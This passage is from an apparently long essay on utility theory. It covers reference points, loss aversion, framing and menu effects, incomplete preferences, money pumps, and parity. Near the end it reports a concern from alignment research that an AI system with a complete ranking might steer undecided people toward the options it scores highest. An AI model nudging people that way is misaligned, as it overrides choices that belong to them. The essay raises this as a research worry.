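Jeffrey sets zero at the utility of something bound to be true. This is a version of a person's expectation, since it averages over everything she thinks might happen. A neutral feeling isn't always easy to find, though it may seem the most natural zero. In Cacioppo and Berntson's evaluative space model, for example, a person who detects nothing good or bad in something is still slightly inclined to approach it.

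The choice of zero doesn't affect which option Clara picks from a fixed set, but it affects whether an experience counts as better than no experience and whether adding a life to the world raises or lowers the total.

Separate scales for good and bad have a similar problem. Suppose Clara's ranking passes every test for subtraction. As Abdellaoui and Gonzales show, her preferences then fix a common unit for v(g) and w(b), but each function's zero is still arbitrary. We can learn that an extra hour with her friend makes up for a certain increase in pain, but not how much good or bad an afternoon contains. We could even replace the badness of a headache with the goodness of being free from one without changing the ranking. Evidence that people have a scale for bad, rather than two scales for different kinds of good, has to come from something other than their choices, such as what they report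 feeling.

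## Values that change with the situation

An analyst can put the zero of a utility scale anywhere without changing the choices it predicts. But people seem to have their own zero, or reference point, and moving it changes what they choose. Reference points are one of the four kinds of context in pjeby's fourth premise, along with the set of options on offer, the wording of the choice, and the chooser's bodily or emotional state. A change in any of these can reverse how someone ranks the same two options. Whether this breaks an axiom depends on whether the options count as the same in both situations, which the axioms don't specify.

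### Gains and losses from a starting point

When economists apply expected-utility theory to money, they usually treat the outcomes as amounts of total wealth. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) thought this was psychologically unrealistic. Someone who bets $20 on a coin toss thinks about winning or losing $20, not about what her total wealth would be after each outcome.

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, gave two groups different versions of the same choice. They asked 126 people to imagine being $300 richer than today and to choose between gaining $100 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining $200. They asked another 128 to imagine being $500 richer and to choose between losing $100 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $200. In both versions, the certain option leaves a person $400 richer than today, and the gamble leaves them $300 or $500 richer.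 But 72% took the certain option in the first version and only 36% in the second. Li and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting mental accounting classic paradigms*, repeated the problem with about 250 people in each group and found that 84% and 44% took the certain option.

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains the pattern by assigning values to changes in wealth rather than to totals. In a version from 1992, a gain of x dollars has the value x^0.88 and a loss of x dollars has the value −2.25 · x^0.88. Each extra dollar therefore matters a little less than the one before, and a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but we can ignore that here:

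| Starting point | Value of the certain option | Value of the gamble | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 richer | 57.5 | 0.5 × 105.9 = 53.0 | Certain gain |
| $500 richer | −129.5 | 0.5 × −238.3 = −119.1 | Gamble |

Ending up $400 richer is worth 57.5 from one starting point and −129.5 from the other. This refutes the assumption that only final wealth matters. It doesn't refute the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if we treat changes in wealth as the outcomes. This is because someone who follows this simplified formula ranks all gambles over gains and losses consistently.

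The reversal also doesn't depend on losses counting for more than gains, which economists call loss aversion. If we replaced 2.25 with 1, the certain loss would be worth −57.5 and the gamble −53.0, so the gamble would still have the higher value. To measure loss aversion, researchers need bets that combine a possible gain with a possible loss.

### How general is loss aversion?

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles. On average, losses weighed 1.955 times as much as gains, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This is a large improvement on the famous figure of 2.25, which came from just 25 graduate students. However, some very high estimates pull the average up. The median of the raw estimates was 1.69 in a working-paper version (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021).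 About half of the studies used university populations. An earlier analysis of 19 estimates from mixed gambles found an average of only 1.31.

Whether the subjects are students may matter a lot. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a coin toss that would win them $10 or lose them $12. Although the toss loses money on average, 60% accepted it, compared with 28% of 437 undergraduates. Economists had predicted 30% for the general population. A general liking for risk doesn't fully explain the result, since only 39% of the sample preferred a 50% chance of $15 to a certain $5.90. Across several surveys, Chapman and colleagues classed about half of the population as "loss tolerant", meaning that they give losses less weight than gains.

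Experimental methods can also make people look more loss averse than they are. In one common method, people accept or reject a series of coin tosses that offer a gain of $100 against losses of $10, $25, $50 and $100. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, calculate that someone who answered at random would appear to weigh losses 3.47 times as heavily as gains, because most of the losses are smaller than the gain. Only 22.8% of their participants accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6 when the list was unbalanced in this way, but 50.7% accepted when the possible losses ranged equally far above and below $6. Loss aversion reappeared with larger amounts. Participants weighed losses 1.16 times as heavily as gains when losses averaged $40, and 1.54 times as heavily when they averaged $100. These bets were hypothetical, but Chapman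 and colleagues used real money.

People's reluctance to trade is another source of evidence. In a well-known experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted about twice as much to sell it as other students would pay for one. David Gal ran a version as a graduate student and got the same result, but noticed that most participants didn't care much about the mugs. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, he began to suspect that inertia made them keep what they had. Zeif and Yechiam found the same reluctance among people who showed no loss aversion in gambles, which suggests that at least part of the reluctance has another cause.

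Brown and colleagues' average is a good summary of the published estimates, but a weight of 2 is a poor guess for any particular person. Prospect theory as a whole has stronger support. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, a 2020 replication with 4,098 people in 19 countries, reproduced the original results for 94% of the items, although some effects were smaller. The case against treating outcomes as totals can therefore hold even if the critics of loss aversion are right.

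### Adding an option nobody wants

Suppose a shopper is choosing between a cheap disk drive with little storage and a more expensive one with plenty. The shop then adds a third drive that costs more than the second and stores slightly less. Nobody has a reason to buy the third drive, but adding it can make the second one more popular. Psychologists call this the attraction effect.

In a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, 106 people chose between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people could also choose a much less attractive pen. Only 2% took the unattractive pen, but 46% took the elegant one. If everyone had a fixed ranking and the two groups were alike, adding an option could not increase the share of people choosing the elegant pen. The result violates the assumption that adding an option doesn't change how someone ranks the existing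 ones. Economists often call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is separate from the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, which concerns lotteries.

A ten-point difference between groups of this size could easily be chance, so the case for the effect depends on replications, which have had mixed results. In 2014 the marketing researchers Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that the effect appeared when numbers described every feature of a product, but usually disappeared when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn also failed to produce it in most of their attempts. The researchers who discovered the effect replied that it occurs only when people notice that the extra option is worse and don't already have a strong preference between the other two. Their reply is reasonable, but it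 means the effect may be uncommon in real shops.

Cao, Tsetsos and Zhang (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, reanalysed experiments in which 144 people chose quickly between two rewards that differed in size and probability. On some trials the screen showed a third reward that they couldn't choose. Earlier researchers had concluded that people chose more accurately when this extra reward was valuable. Cao and colleagues found the same pattern on trials that had the same two options and no third reward, so it came from how the researchers had put the options together. But something like the attraction effect remained. People picked the better option more often when the extra reward was similar to it but worse, and less often when it was similar but better.

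### When the menu carries information

Another kind of menu effect has a simpler explanation. In an example that Srivastava and Schrater take from a 1957 book on game theory, a diner hears that a restaurant serves salmon and steak, and orders salmon. When the waiter mentions that there are also frog legs, the diner switches to steak, because frog legs suggest that the kitchen has a skilled chef who won't burn it.

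Srivastava and Schrater built a model in which people learn values from such clues. A person in the model never observes how good an option is by itself. She learns only which option was best in each set she has met. Suppose that in restaurants with the short menu, salmon was the best choice with probability 0.7 and steak with probability 0.3, and that the figures were the other way round in restaurants with frog legs. If she thinks there is a probability p that she is in the first kind of restaurant, the two dishes score:

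- salmon: 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p)
- steak: 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p)

When only the short menu is visible, p is 1 and salmon scores higher than steak, 0.7 to 0.3. If the frog legs lower p to 0.2, steak scores higher, 0.62 to 0.38. With suitable assumptions about past experience, the model can also produce the attraction effect. It reduces to an ordinary ranking if preferences are consistent and transitive across menus and if knowing which options appeared together in the past provides no useful information.

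The model gives a plausible account of where preferences come from, but Srivastava and Schrater go too far when they argue that no utility function can depend on both an option and its context. The four probabilities in the example already form such a function. Expected-utility theory can also explain the diner's choice without one, because ordering steak is a gamble on the chef's skill. If a good steak has a utility of 10, salmon 6 and a burnt steak 0, then a diner who sees a 40% chance of a good chef expects a utility of 4 from steak and orders salmon. If the frog legs raise the diner's estimate of that chance to 80%, the expected utility of steak rises to 8 and the diner orders it, even though the utility of each outcome is unchanged.

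### The same deaths in different words

Wording can reverse a preference without giving people any new information. In Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, people imagined that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group chose between the certain death of 400 people and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, and 78% preferred the gamble.

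Both groups faced the same numbers of deaths with the same probabilities, so the reversal violates invariance, the assumption that equivalent descriptions of a choice lead to the same preference. Prospect theory explains the reversal by a change in reference point. The word "saved" encourages people to compare the outcomes with 600 deaths, so they see gains, while "die" encourages them to compare the outcomes with no deaths, so they see losses.

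One objection is that people might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", because the sentence doesn't mention the other 400. The psychologist David Mandel found that the reversal disappeared when the sentence said "exactly 200", but Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson still found it with wording that precise. According to *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, the effect is weaker when the same person sees both versions.

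Some other effects of this kind don't hold up. In the original version of one problem, 68% of people said they would make a 20-minute trip to save $5 on a $15 calculator, but only 29% would do so for a $125 calculator. In Li and Feldman's replication, the figures were 11% and 7%. They repeated 17 classic problems and found clear support for 11, mixed support for three and none for three.

### Choosing while hungry

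A person's bodily state can affect a choice in two ways. Hunger at the time of eating changes the outcome itself, because food is more enjoyable to a hungry person. Hunger at the time of choosing can also affect the choice, but it shouldn't if the food comes later.

In 1998 the psychologists Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen separated the two by asking about 200 office workers in Amsterdam to pick a snack for the following week. The options included healthy snacks such as apples and unhealthy ones such as chocolate bars. This is how many chose an unhealthy snack:

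| When the snack would arrive | Hungry when choosing | Not hungry when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| At a time when they would probably be hungry | 78% | 56% |
| Just after lunch | 42% | 26% |

The rows show that people took their future hunger into account, as they should, but the columns show that their present hunger also affected the choice. This contradicts the hidden assumption that the value of a future outcome stays the same when the person's present state changes. At any one moment, each worker could still have had a complete and transitive ranking of the snacks.

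Emotions probably have similar effects. For instance, good and bad feelings become more opposed around events that matter to people, so someone waiting for exam results may find it harder to see both the good and the bad in a mixed prospect.

### Writing the context into the outcome

The usual way to defend utility functions is to describe the outcomes in more detail. The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known examples of choices that seem to need this. In one, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, because taking the last one would be rude, but takes an apple when there are two. If we describe her options only as "an apple" and "nothing", her preference reverses. But we can predict both choices if we assign a utility of 0 to "the last apple", 1 to nothing, and 2 to "an apple that leaves one for someone else".

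In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. As in the frog legs example, the man learns something from the extra option, in this case about his acquaintance. Sen also compares someone who fasts with someone who starves. Both eat nothing, but only the person who fasts has turned food down, and that may be the point of the fast. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are inconsistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

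The same repair is available for all four kinds of context:

| Context | Coarse description | Description with the context added |
|---|---|---|
| Reference point | Being $400 richer | Being $400 richer after losing $100 |
| Other options | Eating an apple | Eating the last apple |
| Wording | 400 people die | 400 people die, and the question mentioned deaths |
| State when choosing | A chocolate bar next Tuesday | A chocolate bar next Tuesday, ordered while hungry |

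Someone might understandably care about a loss or about leaving an apple for others, but it is much harder to see why a government should care which words appeared in the question. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome turned this difference into a rule that we should count two outcomes as different if, and only if, they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

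In Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could be in the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences form a circle, so they seem to violate transitivity. Maurice can reply that staying at home is two different outcomes, depending on whether he has turned down Rome or the mountains. Under Broome's rule, this reply works only if it is rational for Maurice to prefer one way of staying at home to the other.

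Without such a rule, transitivity would rule out nothing, because anyone with circular preferences could remove the circle by counting one outcome as two. But the rule requires a judgement about what it is rational to care about, and the axioms don't provide one. Someone who agrees with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume that no preference is irrational in itself can't use the rule to exclude any distinction.

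Splitting outcomes also creates pairs of outcomes that nobody could choose between. Completeness now requires Maurice to rank staying at home after turning down Rome against staying at home after turning down the mountains. He can never face that choice, because the options in front of him already fix which trip he turns down. We could ask him which he prefers, but no choice could reveal the answer, so the repaired function depends partly on preferences that have no direct connection with behaviour.

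### The price of a finer description

If options are described coarsely, choices that change with the situation contradict a utility function. Describing the options in enough detail makes the choices fit one, but the function then loses predictive power. In the extreme case, any behaviour counts as maximising utility.

If ten options have fixed utilities, ten numbers are enough to predict a choice from each of the 1,013 possible menus with two or more options. If an option can have a different utility on every menu, the function needs 5,110 numbers. Even after watching someone choose from 1,000 of the menus, we could not predict her choices from the other 13.

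Adding a little context can avoid both problems. If Amartya takes the medium slice of cake because he never takes the largest, we can predict that he will take the large slice when an extra-large one appears. That prediction could be wrong, so the description still has some predictive content. We need to decide which features of the context matter before looking at the choices they are supposed to explain.

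Reference points are a good test case for the idea that values change with the situation, because a researcher who can pick one after seeing the results can explain almost anything. *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence* (Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory that people measure outcomes against what they expected. The study first used a separate set of choices to estimate how much weight each of 500 students gave to gains and losses. The students then decided how many rows of blurry Greek text to transcribe. They had a 50% chance of earning 20 cents a row. Otherwise they would get either $20 or nothing, however much they had transcribed. In one condition they had a 45% chance of the $20 and a 5% chance of nothing, and in the other these chances were reversed.

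The fixed payment doesn't depend on effort, so a utility function over money and work implies that its size shouldn't affect how much anyone works. But if students compare their pay with what they expected, a high chance of getting $20 makes low earnings feel like a loss. Loss-averse students should then work more, and gain-seeking students, who care more about gains than losses, should work less. In this experiment and a second one on trading, which had 1,024 participants, about three-quarters of people were loss averse and one-quarter were gain-seeking. In both, people's first set of choices predicted how they would respond to the change in expectations. The theory predicts that gain-seeking people will respond in the opposite direction from loss-averse people, but on average they did so in only one of the experiments.

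This is fairly good evidence that a description of outcomes can include expectations and still make testable predictions. It also supports pjeby's premise about context and shows that the effects of context can be regular enough to model. The model requires a reference point and a weight on losses for each person, as well as the values of the outcomes. Campos-Mercade and colleagues acknowledge that other factors, such as attention, probably matter too.

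### Which changes would people stand by?

A model that predicts choices well may be the wrong one to follow when making them. A utility function that includes the wording of the disease problem could predict what officials will do, but no official should want advice that changes when the same outcomes are described as deaths instead of lives saved. Tversky and Kahneman concluded in 1986 that no theory can be both an adequate standard for choice and an accurate description of it, because people violate rules, such as invariance, that any adequate standard must include.

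Whether a change counts as a violation depends on whether the two situations are equivalent. The psychologist Frisch separates true framing effects from pseudo framing effects. In a true framing effect, people respond to a difference they would call irrelevant, which makes it doubtful that their choices reveal any stable preference. In a pseudo framing effect, the researcher was wrong to treat the two situations as equivalent. One way to tell which kind of effect it is is to show people both versions and ask whether the difference should matter. Sen's guest would say it matters whether the apple is the last one, but most people would probably not say it matters which description of the disease programmes they read.

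Identifying a mistake doesn't tell us how to correct it. Suppose an official prefers the certain option when the question is about lives saved and the gamble when it is about deaths, and agrees that the two questions are the same. She knows that one of her answers has to change, but her choices don't show which one, so an adviser can't infer her true utility function by removing the effect of the wording. She may have to reconsider the risk, or she may have had no settled preference before anyone asked.

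Loss aversion is harder to classify. The economist Richard Thaler asked 25 managers from one company whether they would accept a project with a 50% chance of gaining $2 million and a 50% chance of losing $1 million for their division. Only three said yes. If losses count 2.25 times as much as gains and we ignore the curve in the value function, the project is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 1, or −0.125, so refusing it is consistent with loss aversion. The chief executive wanted all 25 projects. Together they have an expected profit of $12.5 million and, if their results are independent, only about a 5% chance of losing money.

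For the company, judging each project separately is a mistake. But a manager who would lose his job over a $1 million loss has a good reason to refuse, and the description of his outcome should include losing his job. If he would refuse even with his job safe, he might change his mind after seeing the figures for all 25 projects, or he might still say that he hates losses enough to pay to avoid them. Someone who suffers more from a loss than she enjoys an equal gain isn't making a mistake by taking that into account, unless she overestimates how bad the loss would feel.

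Asking what people endorse on reflection can't remove context altogether, because they are also in a particular state when they reflect. An office worker who is hungry when he orders a chocolate bar for next week may call it a sensible treat, then call it a lapse after lunch. If hunger made him misjudge how much he would want the chocolate next week, we have a reason to trust his second judgement. If he predicted that correctly and simply cares less about his health when he is hungry, we need another reason to favour the judgement he made after eating.

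## Options that people cannot rank

Someone may think hard about two options and still be unable to rank them. The completeness axiom of expected-utility theory rules this out. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) report in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that even the theory's founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, found it "very dubious" whether the axiom was an appropriate idealisation. The mathematician Robert Aumann thought that none of the theory's axioms describes people accurately, but he singled out completeness as "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", meaning as a standard for how people ought to choose.

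A person with no preference between two options may be indifferent, or she may have a preferential gap, meaning she regards neither option as at least as good as the other. Either way, she might toss a coin if she had to pick, so we can't tell which is true from a single choice.

### The small-improvement test

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) explains how to tell indifference from a gap in preferences. Suppose a woman has no preference between two pots that each hold ten dollar bills. If we add a dollar to one pot, she will prefer it, so she was indifferent. Now suppose she has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If we add a dollar to the egg, she may still have no preference, even though she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. In that case she has a gap, because if she had valued the egg and the album equally, the extra dollar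 would have made her prefer the egg.

The test can mislead when people can't detect small differences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes. The drinker is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Three lumps are an improvement on one, but still aren't preferred to two. By the test, there would be a gap between one lump and two, though the drinker just can't tell them apart.

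The test therefore assumes that indifference is transitive. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which such tests reveal incompleteness. They suggest that the results threaten rational choice only if the person's preferences are complete. This makes sense, because the coffee drinker has complete preferences and violates transitivity, while the woman who cannot rank the egg against the album does not violate it.

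### Unable to rank, or unwilling to let go?

taw's double "no" looks like a wide gap, since it usually survived an offer of several of one goal for one of the other. The rival explanation is that people favour what they already have. Suppose a woman values the egg and the album at 100 each but counts losses double. If she holds the album, swapping it for the egg and a dollar means gaining 101 and losing 200, so she refuses. If she holds the egg, she refuses the album and a dollar for the same reason. She seems to have a gap even though she values the two equally.

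We can avoid this problem by running the test on someone who owns neither item. She would compare 101 with 100 and take the egg with the dollar. Because taw always imagined already having one of the goals, only the refusals to trade one for several count against the rival explanation.

Both explanations could also be true. Someone who can't rank two goals has no reason to give up the one she has, so she may keep it out of habit. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok say in a 2002 draft of *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that incomplete preferences leave room for a bias towards the status quo. This might also help explain why Zeif and Yechiam found people reluctant to trade even when they showed no loss aversion in gambles.

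### Gaps between two scales

If we keep good and bad on separate scales, one option clearly beats another only when it is better on one scale and no worse on the other. This rule ranks four of the six possible pairs of Clara's afternoons. It can't rank seeing her friend with a headache (7 for good, 6 for bad) against the quiet afternoon (2 and 0) or the afternoon in bed (1 and 5). Raising the good in the visit from 7 to 8 leaves both pairs unranked, so they look like gaps under the small-improvement test.

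If ratings for good and bad were random and unrelated, the rule would leave half of all pairs unranked. Each further unrelated scale would halve the share of pairs it could rank, so with ten scales it would rank only about one pair in 500. People can rank more pairs than this. Almost anyone, for example, would accept a very slight headache to see an old friend. Separate scales therefore make it possible for a person to have pairs she cannot rank, but how many she has depends on which trade-offs she can make.

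### The partial-order debate of 2010

In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, pjeby argued that human preferences usually form only a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. A utility function ranks every pair, and pjeby said its ranking is noise for the pairs that the person does not rank.

pjeby compared preferences to predicate dispatch, a programming technique in which a program applies the most specific rule that fits a situation. A rule about penguins overrides a rule about birds, because every penguin is a bird. But suppose a shop has one discount for pensioners and another for bulk orders. Neither rule is more specific, so the program can't tell which to apply when a pensioner orders in bulk. pjeby wanted such a program to report the conflict, which often means that someone forgot to write down a rule. If every rule had a priority number, the program would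 apply one of the discounts and nobody would learn that anything was missing. People, pjeby thought, pass such conflicts up to conscious thought and often look for a way to satisfy both preferences.

A participant called Perplexed replied that choosing consistently requires comparing the options on a single axis. Perplexed agreed that a full ranking loses information, but said this happens only at the moment of decision. Until then, the decision maker keeps track of how good each result would be in each state of the world. For example, carrying an umbrella is better if it rains and worse if it doesn't. She only needs to combine the two into one ranking, using the probability of rain, when she leaves the house.

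This explains uncertainty about the world well, but pjeby was talking about unsettled values. The woman choosing between the egg and the album may know everything relevant about both, and then she has no probabilities to average over.

pjeby also claimed that an agent that ranks options by one number can't notice that it is unsure. Another participant answered that the agent can keep track of how uncertain its estimates are and look for more information when that would help. Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 20, so that both have an expected utility of 10. If the agent can find out B's value before choosing, it will get 20 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 15. It should therefore pay anything up to 5 to find out.

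pjeby objected that this adds a second system for managing uncertainty, which makes the model less simple. But finding out is just another option with its own expected utility, so pjeby's claim is wrong about this kind of doubt. The calculation does assume that B already has a value for the agent to discover. A woman who is still working out how much her wedding album matters to her may not have one yet.

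Someone then asked whether pjeby welcomed money pumps, which are series of trades that a person accepts one by one but that together leave her worse off. pjeby answered that a partial order isn't circular, and that a person who faced a money pump would soon make up her mind about the options involved. Until then, she might have no reason to. pjeby saw little point in working out which of two tortures is worse unless the choice is going to come up.

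Gustafsson's book has a good answer to this last point. A calculator can work out any sum someone enters without having every answer stored. Similarly, a person satisfies completeness if she would arrive at a ranking whenever she compared two options. This answer works for the tortures, but not for taw, who compared the goals and still had no ranking.

### Preferring only when every function agrees

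Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested that a theory without completeness would need "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't develop one. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept a single function. If a person prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery has a higher expected utility, and if she is indifferent, the two have the same expected utility. But a higher number no longer implies a preference, so we can't tell from the function which options she can't rank. One of the paper's theorems was wrong, and Aumann (1964) showed that it needed either a stronger continuity assumption or preferences defined by a finite number of functions.

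Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, use a set of utility functions instead of a single one. A person weakly prefers one lottery to another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. If some functions favour the first lottery and others favour the second, she cannot rank them. For any finite list of outcomes, and many infinite ones, such a set exists exactly when her preferences are transitive and satisfy the independence axiom and a suitable continuity axiom. McCarthy and colleagues show that a weaker, widely used form of continuity is not always enough when the space of options has uncountably many dimensions.

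Suppose Clara can no longer say exactly how much her headaches count. She is sure only that one unit of bad outweighs at least half a unit of good and at most two units. We can represent her with two functions, u₁ = g − b/2 and u₂ = g − 2b:

| Afternoon | Good, bad | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, no headache | 7, 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Friend and headache | 7, 6 | 4 | −5 |
| No friend, no headache | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 |
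| No friend, headache | 1, 5 | −1.5 | −9 |

Both functions rank the visit with a headache above the afternoon in bed, so five of the six pairs have a ranking. Only the visit with a headache and the quiet afternoon are still unranked. Raising the good in the visit to 8 gives it scores of 5 and −4, which doesn't change this. If the headache is reduced to 2 instead, the visit scores 6 and 3 and ranks above the quiet afternoon on both functions.

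The same functions also apply to risky choices. If the visit brings a headache of 6 with probability p, its expected utilities are 7 − 3p and 7 − 12p. Both are above 2 when p is less than 5/12, or about 42%. Clara therefore prefers to see her friend if the chance of a headache is 40%, but has no preference if it is 50%.

Adding a function for every exchange rate between a half and two would not change the ranking, because whenever the functions for the two extreme rates rank a pair the same way, so do all the functions between them. If we replaced the two functions with g and −b, we would get the earlier rule that ranked only four pairs. Keeping good and bad completely separate is therefore a special case of this theory, in which Clara accepts no trade-offs.

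We can also combine Clara's two functions into one. Their average, g − 1.25b, agrees with her on all five pairs she ranks. It also ranks the pair she doesn't, scoring the quiet afternoon at 2 and the visit with a headache at −0.5. But if we weight u₁ at 80% and u₂ at 20%, the visit scores 2.2 and ranks above the afternoon, which still scores 2. The 2002 draft proves that adding suitably scaled functions from the set always gives a single function of Aumann's kind.

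This makes pjeby's complaint about noise more precise. A total order can preserve all of Clara's preferences, and in a one-off choice it will then never rank an option first when she prefers another one on offer. But it also ranks options that she left unranked, and that ranking depends on weights that someone else chose.

### Money pumps for people with gaps

Thornley credits the simplest money pump against incomplete preferences to the philosopher Ruth Chang. A woman has the egg. A trader offers her the album for it, then offers to give the egg back for the album plus a dollar. She cannot rank the two options at either step, so she may accept both trades and end up a dollar poorer. But she may also refuse the second trade, and Gustafsson acknowledges that this makes the scheme a poor way to exploit anyone.

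Gustafsson therefore designs a scheme in which she seems to have no choice. It relies on a principle of caution: don't turn down an offer if doing so could leave you with something worse and couldn't get you anything you prefer. The woman knows that the trader will make four offers for her egg, in this order, and will stop as soon as she accepts one:

1. the egg minus $1
2. the egg minus $2
3. the album
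4. the album minus $1

If she refuses every offer, she keeps the egg. She reasons backwards from the last offer, where she has a gap between the egg and the album minus $1 and so could choose either. If she refuses the album, she might end up with the album minus $1, and she can't get anything she prefers to the album. Being cautious, she would take the album. So when the trader offers the egg minus $2, her choice is between that and the album, and again she could choose either. If she refuses the first offer, she might end up with the egg minus $2, and she can't get anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays a dollar for an egg she already had.

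The argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Thornley suggests that she instead follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. In the simple scheme, once she has given up the egg, she won't accept the egg minus a dollar. In the longer one, she refuses the egg minus $2 because she has turned down the egg minus $1, and she refuses the album minus $1 because she has turned down the album. If she refuses the first offer, she can then end up only with the egg or the album, so she has no reason to pay. Thornley shows that the policy never requires her to act against a preference, provided her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers.

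Gustafsson objects that an egg she has already given up is a sunk cost and shouldn't affect what she does next. But if she remembers the egg and so keeps the album, she doesn't pass up anything she prefers, since she doesn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

A stronger criticism is that the policy gradually fills in her gaps. After she swaps the egg for the album, she acts as though she prefers the album to the egg minus a dollar. Chance events can force her to fill them in earlier. Suppose a coin decides which choice she gets:

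- Heads: the egg, or the album minus $1.
- Tails: the album, or the egg minus $1.

She has a gap in both cases, so she might take the album minus $1 after heads and the egg minus $1 after tails. That gives her an even chance of the egg or the album, minus $1. If she made the opposite choice each time, she would have the same even chance and keep the dollar. Thornley's policy doesn't help, because she hasn't turned anything down before the toss. She has to decide in advance what she will do in each case.

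The more situations like this she might face, the more she has to plan ahead, and the more she behaves like someone with a single utility function. But she can follow a plan to take the egg and still feel that neither the egg nor the album is at least as good as the other. The money pumps therefore show that people with gaps in their rankings need to plan, but not that rational people have no gaps.

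Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, taking replies like Thornley's as a reason to doubt decision-tree separability itself. They note that many decision theorists require only that some complete, coherent ranking fit a person's preferences. Clara meets this standard because the average of her two functions gives one.

### Parity and incommensurability

Philosophers disagree about what a gap is. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. A career in law and a career as a clarinettist might be an example. Raz also argued that refusing to make some comparisons is part of valuing certain things. Someone who would name a price for a friendship, for example, doesn't value it as a friend does. Such a refusal might also explain a double "no" like taw's,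 at least when one of the goals involves other people.

Chang thinks that many such options are comparable. She argues that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In her best-known example, Mozart is clearly more creative than a terrible painter. She then imagines a series of slightly better painters that ends with Michelangelo. If a small improvement can't turn two comparable things into incomparable ones, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. But neither is more creative than the other, and the small-improvement test shows that they aren't equal, so they are on a par. A critic can reply that this argument works like the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to destroy a heap, although removing enough grains does.

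A utility function has no room for parity either, because one real number can only be higher than another, lower or equal.

On another view, Clara does have a complete ranking, based on a single exchange rate between good and bad, but there is no fact about which rate it is. Her preferences would then be indeterminate. If they are instead incomplete, her two functions together describe them fully. Gustafsson (2015), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that this difference matters for money-pump arguments.

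Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the idea of incommensurable values to argue against representing people with utility functions. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then weighs those values against each other where she can, and finally chooses. The second step can leave some options unranked.

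Their practical concern is that an AI system with a complete ranking might steer people who haven't made up their minds, for example towards the career it scores highest. They would rather the system's ranking leave out comparisons that people haven't made. They also suggest that people are usually willing to weigh their values against each other within one context, such as work or parenthood, even if they won't do so across their whole lives. This fits taw's experience that similar goals were easier to compare.

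## Can pleasure make up for suffering?

Someone who can't rank two careers may be able to leave them unranked. But to judge whether a life, or a possible future for the world, is good overall, we have to decide whether the happiness in it makes up for the suffering. Bentham proposed adding up the pleasure and subtracting the pain. His view is about how we should count value, and it could be right even if nobody's brain calculates value this way.

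Critics of Bentham's view often run together three claims:

- Pain and pleasure come from different mechanisms.
- A pain matters more than an equally intense pleasure.
- Some suffering is so bad that no amount of pleasure can make up for it.

A single scale can give pain more weight than pleasure, and that weight can grow with intensity. For example, if a pain of intensity s counts as s², a pain of intensity 10 counts as 100, and 101 units of pleasure still outweigh it. But if there is some suffering that no amount of pleasure can make up for, no finite weight is large enough, so only this claim is a problem for a single scale.

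### What different mechanisms can show

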